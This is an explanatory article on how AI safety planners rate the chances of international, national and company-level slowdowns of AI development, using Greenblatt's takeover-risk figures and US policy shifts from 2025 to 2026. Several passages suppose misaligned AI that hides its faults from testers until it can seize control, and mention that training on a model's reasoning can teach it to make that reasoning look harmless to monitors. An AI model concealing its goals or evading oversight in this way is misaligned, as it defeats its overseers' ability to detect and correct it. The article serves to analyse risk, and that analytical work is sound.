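# How likely AI safety planners think coordination on AI is, and how their estimates have changed

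## What are the levels of coordination, and what does a probability of one mean?

Coordination on AI means agreement among the companies and governments that build the most capable AI systems to develop them more slowly or more carefully than they would in open competition. A small literature on the subject comes from researchers who plan for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. They worry mainly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. If misaligned systems became capable enough, they might seize control from humans, which these researchers call AI takeover. Developers can do more to prevent takeover if they have more time, and how much time they have depends largely on who has agreed to slow down. Planners therefore sort possible futures by the amount of coordination, and some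 have assigned probabilities to them.

### Why a race leaves little time for safety work

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Those six months are its lead time, or how long it can slow down before the rival catches up. Each month that its staff and chips spend on safety instead of the next model uses up a month of the lead. Once the lead is gone, the company must either return to full speed or let a rival, possibly a less careful one, move ahead. A state racing another state has the same problem, and also fears a decisive military disadvantage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that racing worsens every risk they consider, because it leaves a developer less able to exercise caution, do alignment research (work on shaping an AI system's goals) or notice signs of danger. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),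 a nonprofit.

Six months might be enough if AI progressed slowly. Many planners expect fast progress, because AI companies are handing AI research to AI systems, and each generation of systems would then speed up work on the next. The most detailed recent plan is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit. In its racing branch, superintelligence arrives about a year after the first AI that automates coding, according to Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*, an explainer from a Japanese consultancy. Daniel Kokotajlo, the nonprofit's director, explained why he thinks a slowdown of a few months is too short in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that a misaligned system that understands its situation may hide the fault until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot rely on testing and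 repair. They may also have to stop several times and redo a training run with a different design, and the delays add up. His co-authors are not all as pessimistic, and Hamamoto reports that they disagree sharply about how dangerous such a short slowdown would be.

Political will is how much governments or companies will give up to reduce the risk from AI. A company with a little political will uses part of its existing lead to slow down. A more committed government can lengthen that lead, for instance by keeping advanced chips from rivals or protecting company secrets from theft. If the rivals are also willing, they can slow down together, and the lead no longer limits how much they can slow. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher saw neither the consensus nor the political will to halt frontier development (work on the most capable systems).

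### The four tiers

AI safety planners sort possible futures into coordination tiers by who agrees to slow down AI development and how firmly. The letters A to E come from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Its abstract lists five plans in descending order of the political will they require.

In the international tier (Plan A), states make a strong, enforced agreement that allows a slowdown of about ten years. In the example from *AI 2040*, which Hamamoto retells, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large datacenters and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, each side sends inspectors to the other's sites, and all new training runs stop until better verification is in place. There is no world regulator. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, each country regulates its own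 companies while the others check. As a backstop, China builds new datacenters in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them. If the deal broke down, each owner would destroy its chips there rather than lose them. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

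In the national tier (Plan B), the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses that time to work on safety, without an international agreement. It can enforce its rules only on companies within its reach. *AI 2040* describes one version, in which the president merges the staff, chips and algorithms of the major US laboratories into a single project under presidential control, offers access to countries that join a US-led coalition, and treats the rest as adversaries. The rivalry with China then moves from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. China keeps racing as well as it can, so the extra time lasts only as long as the US keeps its wider lead.

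In the cautious-leader tier (Plan C), the leading developer uses its lead, roughly two to nine months, to work on misalignment. It does so without strong government backing, and nothing outside the company obliges it to continue. The *AI 2040* version begins when talks fail because China insists on verifying compliance for itself and the US refuses to let Chinese inspectors into American datacenters. The leading US laboratory pauses anyway, on the verge of fully automating its research, but the pause ends when competitors catch up. According to the abstract of Greenblatt's post, a company can hope in so short a time for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, in which AI systems take over the work from humans.

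In the reckless-leader tier (Plans D and E), the leading company does not take misalignment seriously. Under Plan D, a small internal team works on it with limited computing power. Under Plan E, almost nobody does, and according to the abstract, the remaining task is to raise political will. Nobody slows down or enforces anything, so no time is gained. In the corresponding chapter of *AI 2040*, the president promises light regulation, and the laboratories race one another as they automate research and publish long model cards (documents about a new model).

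### How the published schemes line up

Barnett and Scher distinguish their scenarios by the role governments play. In the one they favour, Off Switch and Halt, the world first builds the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects, and later uses them for a global moratorium that might last decades. In the US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. Light-Touch is close to the present arrangement, with private companies developing AI under limited government intervention. Under Threat of Sabotage, the great powers keep AI below some danger threshold by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. That works only if each can monitor the other and strike before the other gains a decisive advantage.

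*AI 2040* has its own lettered plans, which Hamamoto sets out from the scenario and its supplements. The closest matches are these:

| Tier | Greenblatt | Barnett and Scher | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | Plan A | Off Switch and Halt | Plan A (verified slowdown); Plan S (indefinite halt) |
| National | Plan B | US National Project, if it spends its lead on safety | Plan B (sabotage China); Plan C+ (domestic regulation), in part |
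| Cautious leader | Plan C | Light-Touch, not distinguished | Plan C (burn the lead) |
| Reckless leader | Plans D and E | Light-Touch, not distinguished | Plans D and E |
| No matching tier | none | Threat of Sabotage | none |

The same letter can refer to different plans in Greenblatt's scheme and in *AI 2040*. In Greenblatt's Plan B, as the abstract describes it, the US government secures a period of lead. Plan B in *AI 2040* is a particular, violent way of getting a lead. Someone could think the first fairly likely and the second very unlikely. Plan C+ in *AI 2040* covers domestic regulation that buys at least two months without sabotage. It belongs in the national tier because the government acts, but the time it gains may put it closer to the cautious leader tier. Anyone converting probabilities between the two schemes has to decide which tier to use for Plan C+.

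The two schemes also measure time differently. Greenblatt counts lead, while Eli Lifland, who wrote the comparison of plans for *AI 2040*, estimates the interval between an AI that automates coding and one capable of takeover. In Hamamoto's table that interval is about one year in a race, 1.1 years when the leading laboratory uses up some of its lead, and six years under the verified slowdown. Compared with the race, a cautious leader gains little more than a month and the international deal gains about five years. The corresponding figures in Greenblatt's scheme are two to nine months and ten years. A company that paused for five weeks would therefore count as Plan C in *AI 2040* but fall short of Greenblatt's two-month minimum.

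The US National Project fits the national tier only because a government runs it. Barnett and Scher describe a government pursuing technological superiority, and if it did so without pausing for safety, it would be a reckless leader. Light-Touch also fits the tiers poorly. It leaves executives and boards in charge whether or not they are careful, so it combines two tiers that other planners separate. Buck Shlegeris, for example, sorts developers by how careful they are.

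Barnett and Scher's moratorium is closer to Plan S than to Plan A, because frontier research stops instead of continuing under supervision. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* is somewhat sympathetic to Plan S but predicts that such a deal would collapse within a decade or so, and it counts Plan S under "Other" in its odds. Its probability for Plan A is therefore lower than its probability for international coordination of any kind. Threat of Sabotage has no tier, because development slows without any agreement to slow it.

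The cases can also follow one another. Barnett and Scher draw their four scenarios as a branching tree in which a Halt may follow any of the other three. A country could start with a careless industry, regulate it after an accident and sign a treaty two years later. That history fits three tiers unless an author specifies which moment counts.

### Two probabilities that readers confuse

The probability that a tier comes about is one quantity. The probability of catastrophe given that tier is another: a conditional probability, the chance of one thing on the assumption that something else holds. A plan can be very safe and very unlikely. If the tiers do not overlap and together cover every case, the two quantities combine into an overall risk:

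P(takeover) = Σ P(tier) × P(takeover | tier)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all the tiers. As an example with two tiers and invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance of coordination, with a 10% risk of takeover, and an 80% chance of a race, with a 50% risk. The overall risk is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 42%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the race to coordination lowers it to 38%. Cutting the risk within the race from 50% to 40% lowers it to 34%. With these numbers, someone who could do either would reduce the risk more by making the race safer, even though coordination is much safer than a race. Greenblatt published both the probability of each of his plans and the risk under it, and used these figures to argue about where effort should go.

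These probabilities are easy to confuse. In the first version of his explainer, Hamamoto presented one percentage as the team's estimated chance of success. He later corrected this to say that the number was Lifland's median estimate of the chance of a great future if governments attempt Plan A. The chance of Plan A happening at all was a separate and much lower figure.

"Catastrophe" also needs a careful definition, because it can cover more than AI takeover. Barnett and Scher give each of their scenarios verbal ratings for the risk of loss of control, misuse, war and the lasting entrenchment of a bad regime. They rate the US National Project low on misuse and high on the other three, and the Halt low on everything except entrenchment, where it is middling. Someone who asks only about takeover will miss most of their objections to the National Project. The chance of avoiding takeover is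 also not the same as the chance of a good future, since humans who keep control of AI can still use it to set up a dictatorship.

A conditional probability also reflects whatever tends to accompany its condition. For example, governments might sign a strict agreement only after a frightening accident, which would itself be evidence that AI is hard to control. The risk given an agreement could then be high even if the agreement itself greatly reduced the danger. Lifland's comparison partly avoids this problem by assuming that each plan is attempted from early 2029, so it comes closer to estimating what each plan would achieve.

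### What a complete estimate specifies

Others can check an estimate only if it includes an event, a deadline and a condition. "A slowdown is unlikely" has none of these. An estimate they could check is "The United States and China will have a verified pause on new training runs in force by the end of 2029, provided that AI has not fully automated AI research before then."

The event being forecast is usually the least clearly defined part of an estimate. 80,000 Hours gives the authors' probability for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more outcomes than the plan as written, though it is unclear how many more. Signing a treaty, keeping it for a year and keeping it for ten are also different events. In the interview extract that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the wartime cooperation of the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials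 on each side in constant contact. He doesn't picture a single signing, so there is no obvious date on which the cooperation would begin.

A forecast of coordination needs a deadline, because otherwise a treaty in 2060 would make it come true. Planners mostly mean coordination before AI systems can take over, so their estimates depend on how soon they expect such systems. An author who comes to expect them two years earlier may give a treaty lower odds without changing their view of diplomacy. Estimates also depend on what counts as success, since governments are more likely to attempt a plan than to attempt it and make it last.

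A revision is a change in an author's stated estimate. It is numerical if the author published both the old and new figures, and verbal if the author published only the direction, as in "I now think this less likely". The size of a numerical revision can be measured only if both figures refer to the same event. For example, Greenblatt gave odds for his own plans in 2025 and was one of five authors who gave odds for the plans in *AI 2040*. The two sets of plans are defined differently, so a gap between the odds doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind. A verbal revision could be a shift of two percentage points or thirty.

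A planner can change his advice without changing his estimate of how likely coordination is. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, whereas in the scenario the deal with China comes before serious domestic regulation. This doesn't necessarily mean he has become more doubtful about an early deal. The reason 80,000 Hours reports is that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. Someone could accept that without changing their estimate of the odds of a treaty.

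## What did planners expect of the US government before 2025, and what changed their minds?

In 2024, many AI safety researchers counted more on promises from AI companies than on laws or treaties. The fullest account of their plan is *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective series of posts on the forum LessWrong by one of the people who first proposed responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities as it builds larger ones, and halts development if it finds them.

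The plan had three steps. The first was to buy time, mainly through these conditional promises and red lines for developers. The second was to build AI systems strong enough to make researchers two or three times as productive, and to control them with makeshift methods that only had to work at that level. The third was to turn the systems' work into technical and policy solutions for superintelligence. The author thinks people put the least effort into this step, which many hoped to improvise.

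The planners assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the immediate future, but they thought there might be enough political will for commitments to pause once the situation became truly dangerous. This plan doesn't fit neatly into any coordination tier. If every leading company had made and kept such a commitment, they would have paused together and none would have needed a lead, but no government would have enforced the pause. The fallback was the cautious-leader tier, which meant winning the race by many months and then using up the lead. The planners much preferred the commitments to pause.

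The series describes one part of the field. A commenter called it "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre in Berkeley, and added that Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had worked to keep other plans alive. MIRI was far more pessimistic about technical work. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI expected loss of control over smarter-than-human AI to end in human extinction. But he saw "a glimmer of hope", writing that policymakers had begun to discuss extinction risk after the release of ChatGPT and that the discussion had improved.

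A week after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alex Lintz, who works on AI policy in the United States, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that many people in AI governance had implicitly expected another Democratic administration. Others had built their plans around one because it seemed more likely to regulate (Lintz 2025, *The Game Board has been Flipped*).

None of these texts gives a probability that the US government would slow AI development. When the same people later write that government action looks less likely, they describe the change in words, with no earlier number to compare against. The retrospective account may also describe the hopes of 2024 as simpler or more naive than they were, because its author wrote it two years later, already believing that many of the governance plans had failed.

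### What the federal government changed in 2025

The main federal AI policy that Trump inherited was Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Biden instructed companies to run safety tests on new models and share the results with the government before release. The order was not designed to slow development. In a reply to *The Game Board has been Flipped*, one forum user pointed out that regulators usually see slower development as an unwanted side effect of higher safety standards. The order mattered to the national tier because a government that wants to secure a lead and use it for safety has to know what its companies have built, and the order gave officials a way to find out.

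Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 revocations in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In the opening section, Trump justified the whole list with reasons about diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and the economy, and did not mention AI.

Trump set out his reasoning on AI three days later in the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. Platformer says Trump's order effectively ended the safety testing requirements,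 though its text sets up a review and leaves agencies to decide case by case.

The US government's aim of dominance makes the international tier less likely, because the United States would have to accept the same limits as China. The effect on the national tier is less clear. A government that wants dominance might well secure the necessary lead, but planners had reason to doubt that this government would use the lead to work on safety.

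In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international meeting on AI policy. According to Platformer, he said that countries would not win at AI through "hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that too much regulation could kill the industry, and suggested that AI companies asking for rules might be trying to crush future competitors. The speech matters mainly for the international tier, because governments would need meetings like this one to work towards an agreement. It also matters for the cautious-leader tier, because a company that wants to slow down can expect little help if officials treat its request for regulation as a trick.

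In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the federal office for testing advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The change affects the national tier most directly, because a government supervising a slowdown would need staff who could examine frontier models. The new name signaled that companies would face less pressure, but in 2026 the administration gave the office a larger role.

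The White House published the action plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan treats AI as a contest with China, and one of its aims is to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Both points weigh against an international agreement. The plan was more mixed for the national tier. It aimed to cut regulation, but also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and asked the renamed centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

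The last change concerned the states. State legislatures can't negotiate with China or protect a national lead, but they can regulate companies that do business in their territory. Their laws partly substitute for federal action and can make a company's voluntary promises legally binding. Republicans in Congress first tried to suspend state AI laws for ten years through a budget bill, but the Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

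Trump returned to the matter in an order of 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so he used indirect means:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them.
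- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing or not enforcing such laws.
- The president's advisers were to draft a federal law that overrides conflicting state laws.

That draft law was meant to exempt state rules on child safety, computing and data centre infrastructure, and a state's own use of AI. The list of exemptions does not name rules against catastrophic risk, but it leaves room for other topics. In the order, Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which could lead to some federal oversight. A strong standard would restore part of what Biden's order had provided. If the standard were weak, it would override stricter state rules and put little in their place.

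### Two posts from January 2025

Two of the posts in which planners rethought their strategy came before almost all of these events. On 2 January 2025, while Biden was still in office, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research posted *What's the short timeline plan?* on LessWrong. He asked what a company should do if it expected to build human-level AI by 2027. He assumed that the company would accept no more than three months of delay and that nobody would stop racing. He also assumed there would be no major international treaties and no major legislation in the United States or Britain. At most, he thought, governments might make some voluntary commitments compulsory and require outside audits.

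In Hobbhahn's default scenario, the US government and military still provide physical and digital protection for one or a few AI projects, almost certainly American, but the government doesn't slow them down. A company then uses its first human-level systems to do a century's worth of safety research in less than a year. This works only if nobody can steal the model and the first system that greatly speeds up research isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. A three-month delay falls at the low end of the cautious-leader tier.

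Hobbhahn called these assumptions conservative and wanted a plan that would hold up if they came true, so they were not a forecast. He based them on his view that there might be only two or three years left, and he listed good international governance among the further things he hoped for. Trump had not yet taken office, so his policies cannot have caused the assumptions.

In a reply to *What's the short timeline plan?*, a commenter named Akash objected that a plan built on these assumptions leaves out work that could make the government more likely to act. He thought planners should be very uncertain about how Washington would react, partly because he considered Trump harder to predict than most presidents. ChatGPT had drawn officials into AI policy faster than many people expected, and the September 2001 attacks had quickly led to the Patriot Act. He thought an AI accident or a convincing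 demonstration might have a similar effect. Another commenter argued that a sudden rise in government involvement would also create an opportunity for a treaty, and that the United States and China might then conclude one within weeks or a year.

Lintz's post appeared on 28 January, eight days after the inauguration. He named seven developments that had made many governance strategies obsolete, including the Trump presidency, shorter timelines, the Chinese company DeepSeek, large investments in data centres and the absence of extinction risk from mainstream discussion of AI. He wrote that it was still unclear whether the new administration would take AI risk seriously, and saw signs in both directions.

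Lintz did come to see some policies as less promising. One was cooperation with the European Union and Britain, because Trump was unlikely to copy their rules and both were already weakening them for fear of retaliation. Another was a federal version of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. He thought international agreements would have to suit Trump in particular. He also thought Trump might be better placed than others to reach a binding treaty with China, just as Richard Nixon, a committed anti-communist, had been able to open relations with Beijing, but that Trump might not want to. The only political odds in the post are the Democrats' chances of winning the House in 2026 (70%), the presidency in 2028 (50%) and the Senate (20%).

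### Policy, timelines and China

Shorter timelines would have affected what planners expected of the US government even if Trump had changed nothing. Lintz cited the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both expected human-level AI within three years. He also cited the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose median date for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs had moved at least five years closer since 2023. On such timelines the technology might arrive during Trump's term, too soon for the 2028 election to make a difference. Lintz wrote that the Democrats could still matter a great deal if timelines were not extremely short.

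A small calculation shows how the two effects interact. Let *s* be the probability that the decisive AI systems arrive before Trump's term ends in January 2029, *a* the chance that his administration acts in time if they do, and *b* the chance that some government acts in time if they arrive later. Then:

P(action) = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

As an invented example, if *s* is 20%, *a* is 20% and *b* is 40%, the chance of action is 36%. If news about AI progress raises *s* to 60%, the chance of action falls to 28%, although nobody has changed their opinion of any government. If instead Trump's policies halve *a* to 10% while *s* stays at 20%, the chance falls only to 34%. With both changes it falls to 22%. The policy news lowers the chance by two percentage points when *s* is 20% and by six when *s* is 60%. An author who reports only that action has become less likely could have made any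 of these changes.

Chinese progress changed expectations by reducing the estimated US lead. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that it could reproduce OpenAI's newest kind of model, which improves its answers by reasoning for longer, at far lower cost. It also published most of its methods. Lintz, who had previously heard that the United States was about two years ahead, now put the gap at roughly three to twelve months, though he noted that American companies keep their best systems private. If he was right, the US lead barely reached the minimum for the national tier. Any president would have faced this problem, even one who wanted to use the lead for safety.

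Lintz concluded that the United States was less likely to win a race alone and impose limits on others, and that an international agreement was therefore far more important than planners had thought. He was unsure whether the same events made an agreement more or less likely. Ebenezer Dukakis, replying to *The Game Board has been Flipped*, thought they might make one more likely. He argued that Trump likes deals and hates losing, so a greater risk of losing the race makes a negotiated end to it more attractive. Another commenter questioned whether the US lead had shrunk so much, and suspected, with less than 70% confidence, that later models would need hundreds of thousands or millions of chips, which China would struggle to obtain under export controls.

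Another forum user, JuliaHP, doubted that the events justified much revision, because many people had predicted most of them, or given them substantial probability, years in advance. For Trump's election in particular, the right amount of revision depends on how likely a planner had thought it was. Someone who gave a Republican victory roughly even odds should already have allowed for it in their 2024 estimate, so the result should have moved that estimate only part of the way. A planner who had assumed a Democratic victory, as Lintz says many did, would have to revise much further, but part of that revision would correct a poor election forecast and have little to do with AI policy.

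### How the planners saw it in 2026

By April 2026 there was more evidence about the administration itself. *Have we already lost?* gives five main reasons for its author's increased pessimism and lists the US government last. Three concern the research community and its companies: voluntary commitments looked unlikely to hold, ambitious technical research had mostly not paid off, and a majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, had gone to Anthropic. The fourth is that AI progress had been faster, and the author could no longer rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028.

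The failure of the commitments matters most for the 2024 plan, which depended on them. According to the author, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies with much looser conditions than Anthropic's, many companies never mentioned ending a deployment, and xAI had plausibly already violated its own policy. Anthropic later loosened its policy too. Federal policy doesn't obviously explain this, because competition would have made the commitments harder to keep under any president, although a government that wanted them kept could have made them mandatory.

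On election night in November 2024, the author thought AI governance was now in "hard mode", and believes events have borne this out. The new administration opposed or revoked many of the domestic developments that had seemed promising. In the author's view, it also made international cooperation on safety much less likely, partly by antagonising American allies. The author is clearly more pessimistic about both national and international coordination than before, but gives no numbers and doesn't say how much of that pessimism would remain if timelines had stayed as they were in 2024.

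### Why some planners still saw room for action

The third part of *Have we already lost?* gives reasons for answering no. Most government AI safety institutes had survived, and so had the safety teams at the leading companies. Voters in both US parties seemed to want slower development of dangerous AI, and SB 1047 had drawn broad public support. The author argued that even the quarrels with Europe might help, because European governments had become more willing to oppose Washington and might take drastic steps if their leaders came to fear a catastrophe. One commenter asked what a European leader could do to slow an American company, and the best answer they could think of was that the Netherlands could withhold the equipment that Taiwan's chip factories depend on.

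The action plan of July 2025 supports this more hopeful reading. It included funding for research on controlling advanced AI and kept an office that tests it, which an administration that had rejected every concern about the technology would have had little reason to do. The Senate vote that month also showed that Congress would not automatically do what the industry wanted. Neither the plan nor the vote amounts to support for a slowdown, but planners who wanted federal action had officials to work with and existing programmes to build on.

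In the spring of 2026 the administration changed course. Anthropic had developed a model called Mythos that was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. According to Platformer, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120. It also discussed an executive order to set up a working group on oversight, with formal government review of new models as one option. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for review by the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Platformer compared the result to the rules under Biden.

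These events fit Akash's argument from January 2025 better than Hobbhahn's working assumption. One alarming capability moved the administration further in a few weeks than a year of advocacy had. But a review before release still falls far short of the national tier, because it lets officials examine a finished model without obliging anyone to train the next one more slowly. Critics also feared that the administration would use a licensing system to block models it considered "woke" or to extract favours from companies.

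*Have we already lost?* acknowledges that Americans distrust AI mostly because of its power use and its threat to jobs, and much less because of the risk of catastrophe. A commenter worried that laws addressing power use and jobs would do nothing about catastrophic risk, or would make later safety laws harder to pass. The commenter preferred that safety advocates offer to accept a federal override of state laws in return for useful federal rules. The commenter also expected AI to become a partisan issue before the 2028 primaries, with at least one party campaigning in favour of it.

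## What probabilities did Ryan Greenblatt publish in October 2025, and what did he conclude from them?

On 7 October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety and security research group Redwood Research, published estimates of how likely misaligned AI is to take over under each of his five plans. He used them to decide where people who want to lower that risk should work. Thezvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt was the second most accurate AI forecaster of 2025 among 413 entries. That record suggests he judges near-term AI progress well, but it is weaker evidence about his takeover estimates, because AI takeover has never happened and forecasts of it can't be scored.

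### The risk under each plan

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. His figure for Plan D was about 45%.

| Plan | Lead or slowdown | Safety effort | Takeover risk given the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Extensive investment under a strong international agreement | 7% |
| B | 1 to 3 years | Focused work during a lead secured by the US government | Presumably between A and D |
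| C | 2 to 9 months | The leading company spends its lead on misalignment | Presumably between A and D |
| D | None to speak of | A small internal team with limited computing power | About 45% |
| E | None | Almost nobody | 75% |

The abstract, which an AI system wrote for an online bibliography, gives the two ends of this range but no separate figures for Plans B and C. It also omits the probabilities that Greenblatt assigned to each plan, so any calculation from the risks alone has to treat those probabilities as unknown.

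In the table, the risk falls by 30 percentage points between Plan E and Plan D, though the only visible change is that a few people inside the company start working on misalignment. That is surprisingly close to the 38-point fall between Plan D and Plan A, where a decade of enforced slowdown replaces a small team's work. Part of the 30-point gap probably reflects the kind of company involved, since one that employs nobody on misalignment is likely to be careless in other ways too, and hiring ten researchers wouldn't fix all of them.

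Under Plan D, according to the abstract, the team's main job is to extract useful research from the company's AI systems and prepare for a "plausibly safe" handoff. Greenblatt's 45% risk estimate means he thought it slightly more likely than not that this would work or prove unnecessary.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says that a ten-year slowdown would probably be too short if only humans did the research. He thinks it could be enough if researchers first built honest, cooperative human-level AI systems and then set vast numbers of them to work on the problem.

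### What the figures imply for overall risk

Write *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* for the chances of the five plans, and *r* for the two risks missing from the table. The overall risk is then:

P(takeover) = 0.07*a* + *r*<sub>B</sub>*b* + *r*<sub>C</sub>*c* + 0.45*d* + 0.75*e*

The effect of shifting probability from one plan to another depends only on the amount shifted and the difference in risk between the two plans. Moving ten percentage points from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.10 × (0.45 − 0.07), or 3.8 points. Moving ten points from Plan E to Plan D lowers it by 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.45), or 3 points. So persuading the worst companies to hire a small safety team would reduce risk about four-fifths as much as getting an international agreement in an equally likely set of Plan D futures.

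Making Plan D, the careless race, safer also lowers the overall risk, and it helps more if Plan D is more likely. If Plan D has a 50% chance, cutting the risk within it from 45% to 37.4% lowers the overall risk by the same 3.8 points. If it has a 30% chance, the risk within it would have to fall to about 32% to have the same effect.

Raising the chance of Plan A by ten percentage points is a lot to ask of political work. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20%, so a ten-point gain would triple the lowest estimate and raise the highest by half. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.38 points. With Plan D at 50%, safety researchers would achieve the same reduction by cutting the risk under that plan by about three-quarters of a point.

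These comparisons use the gap between two plans' estimates as the effect of moving from one plan to the other, which favors Plan A. Governments that reached an agreement on their own would probably be more committed to it than governments that campaigners had barely persuaded. An agreement between reluctant governments might have weaker inspections or collapse sooner, in which case the 7% estimate would be too low for it.

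### Why he favoured Plans C and D

Greenblatt concluded that people should aim mainly to advance Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. The abstract omits the steps in his reasoning, but his figures and descriptions of the plans suggest what they were.

Plans A and B need governments to make large sacrifices, and a safety researcher has little influence over whether they do. Most of the risk also comes from the other plans. One percentage point of probability on Plan D adds more than six times as much risk as one point on Plan A. Better methods would help under Plan D, which has a team to use them, but nobody would apply them under Plan E. Plan C adds a leader who will spend months on misalignment, which would give researchers more time and computing power to use good methods. Under both C and D, people inside the company decide how much safety work happens,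 which explains the emphasis on staff and leadership.

Greenblatt's conclusion is about where an extra person can change the most, so it doesn't depend on Plans C and D being good outcomes. A 45% chance of takeover under Plan D is terrible, and the 38-point gap between Plans A and D is why people want Plan A.

An earlier Redwood post, *Ten people on the inside*, has some practical advice for these conditions. If a careless company leads the field, the more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can import, even if they do less to make their own products safer. If the careless company is level with several competitors, its safety staff should concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe, and can leave research that benefits everyone to the other companies.

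The same post recommends doing research now on safety techniques that a company could later apply with few resources. It gives this as an important reason for Redwood's work on AI control, meaning methods that limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. Such techniques suit Plan D, where the team has little computing power, and a Plan C company could use them too. If a technique lowers the risk by five percentage points under both plans, and the two plans together have a 60% chance, the overall risk falls by three points. Counting only the benefit under Plan D would understate the value of this research.

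*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* offers a reason not to specialise too far. It uses the example of Google's April 2025 safety plan, which the author considers the best from any leading AI company. The author lists eight of the conditions the plan depends on, and the plan fails if any one of them is false. If eight conditions each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all of them would hold only 43% of the time. The author prefers plans that can succeed in several ways. That advice also applies to the tiers. Research that only helps a careful leader is wasted if the leader is careless, and a treaty campaign achieves little if the decisive systems arrive before governments act. People who accept Greenblatt's priorities could still want some of the field working on the other plans.

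### The case for putting politics first

When the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, one commenter replied that getting from Plan D to Plan A starts with collective agreement on the problem, and that "we are far from it". The commenter runs a think tank that briefs officials in Europe and at international bodies, and has argued at length that the field should move people from research into advocacy. The commenter admits this interest, which is a reason to give the comment less weight, but has also spent two years meeting with those officials as part of the same work.

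Going from Greenblatt's 45% estimate of takeover risk to his 7% estimate removes about 84% of the risk. Most of that reduction depends on political will, partly because governments that care will enforce precautions and partly because it gives technical researchers more time.

The commenter then argues that companies already neglect safety measures they know about. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gives Anthropic the highest overall score, 35%. A company that combined the best practices already found in the industry would score 59%. Anthropic has also more than once accidentally trained its models on their written reasoning, a mistake it could have avoided without any new discovery. Researchers read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and such training can teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless.

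If companies leave known measures unused, inventing more will do little to make Plan D safer. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood has said something similar. Five years ago he thought that solving misalignment would take deep new insights. He now sees about forty measures, none of which seems especially hard, that would deal with much of the problem. But he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to carry out. He described these changes in words rather than as probabilities.

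The commenter thinks the obstacle is what officials believe, and says most of the people who organise AI summits or work at the United Nations, the OECD and the European Commission have never had a conversation about losing control of AI. Forty members of the US Congress, about 7%, had discussed human-level AI or loss of control in public, and the number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. The commenter counts only about three who have gone much further, including two senators who introduced a bill to make developers test their most advanced systems for scheming and loss of control.

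On this view, some 100 to 1,000 people, a few of them inside AI companies, make the decisions about political will. The field's effort does not reflect this. A 2025 estimate found about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and the commenter wants at least as many advocates as researchers, possibly three times as many.

### Can advocates move governments in time?

Greenblatt and the commenter disagree about tractability, or how much a given amount of effort would change, but not necessarily about the probabilities. The commenter objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed, when advocates could try to raise it. The commenter uses Greenblatt's 7% and 45%, and says that the exact values matter less than the direction.

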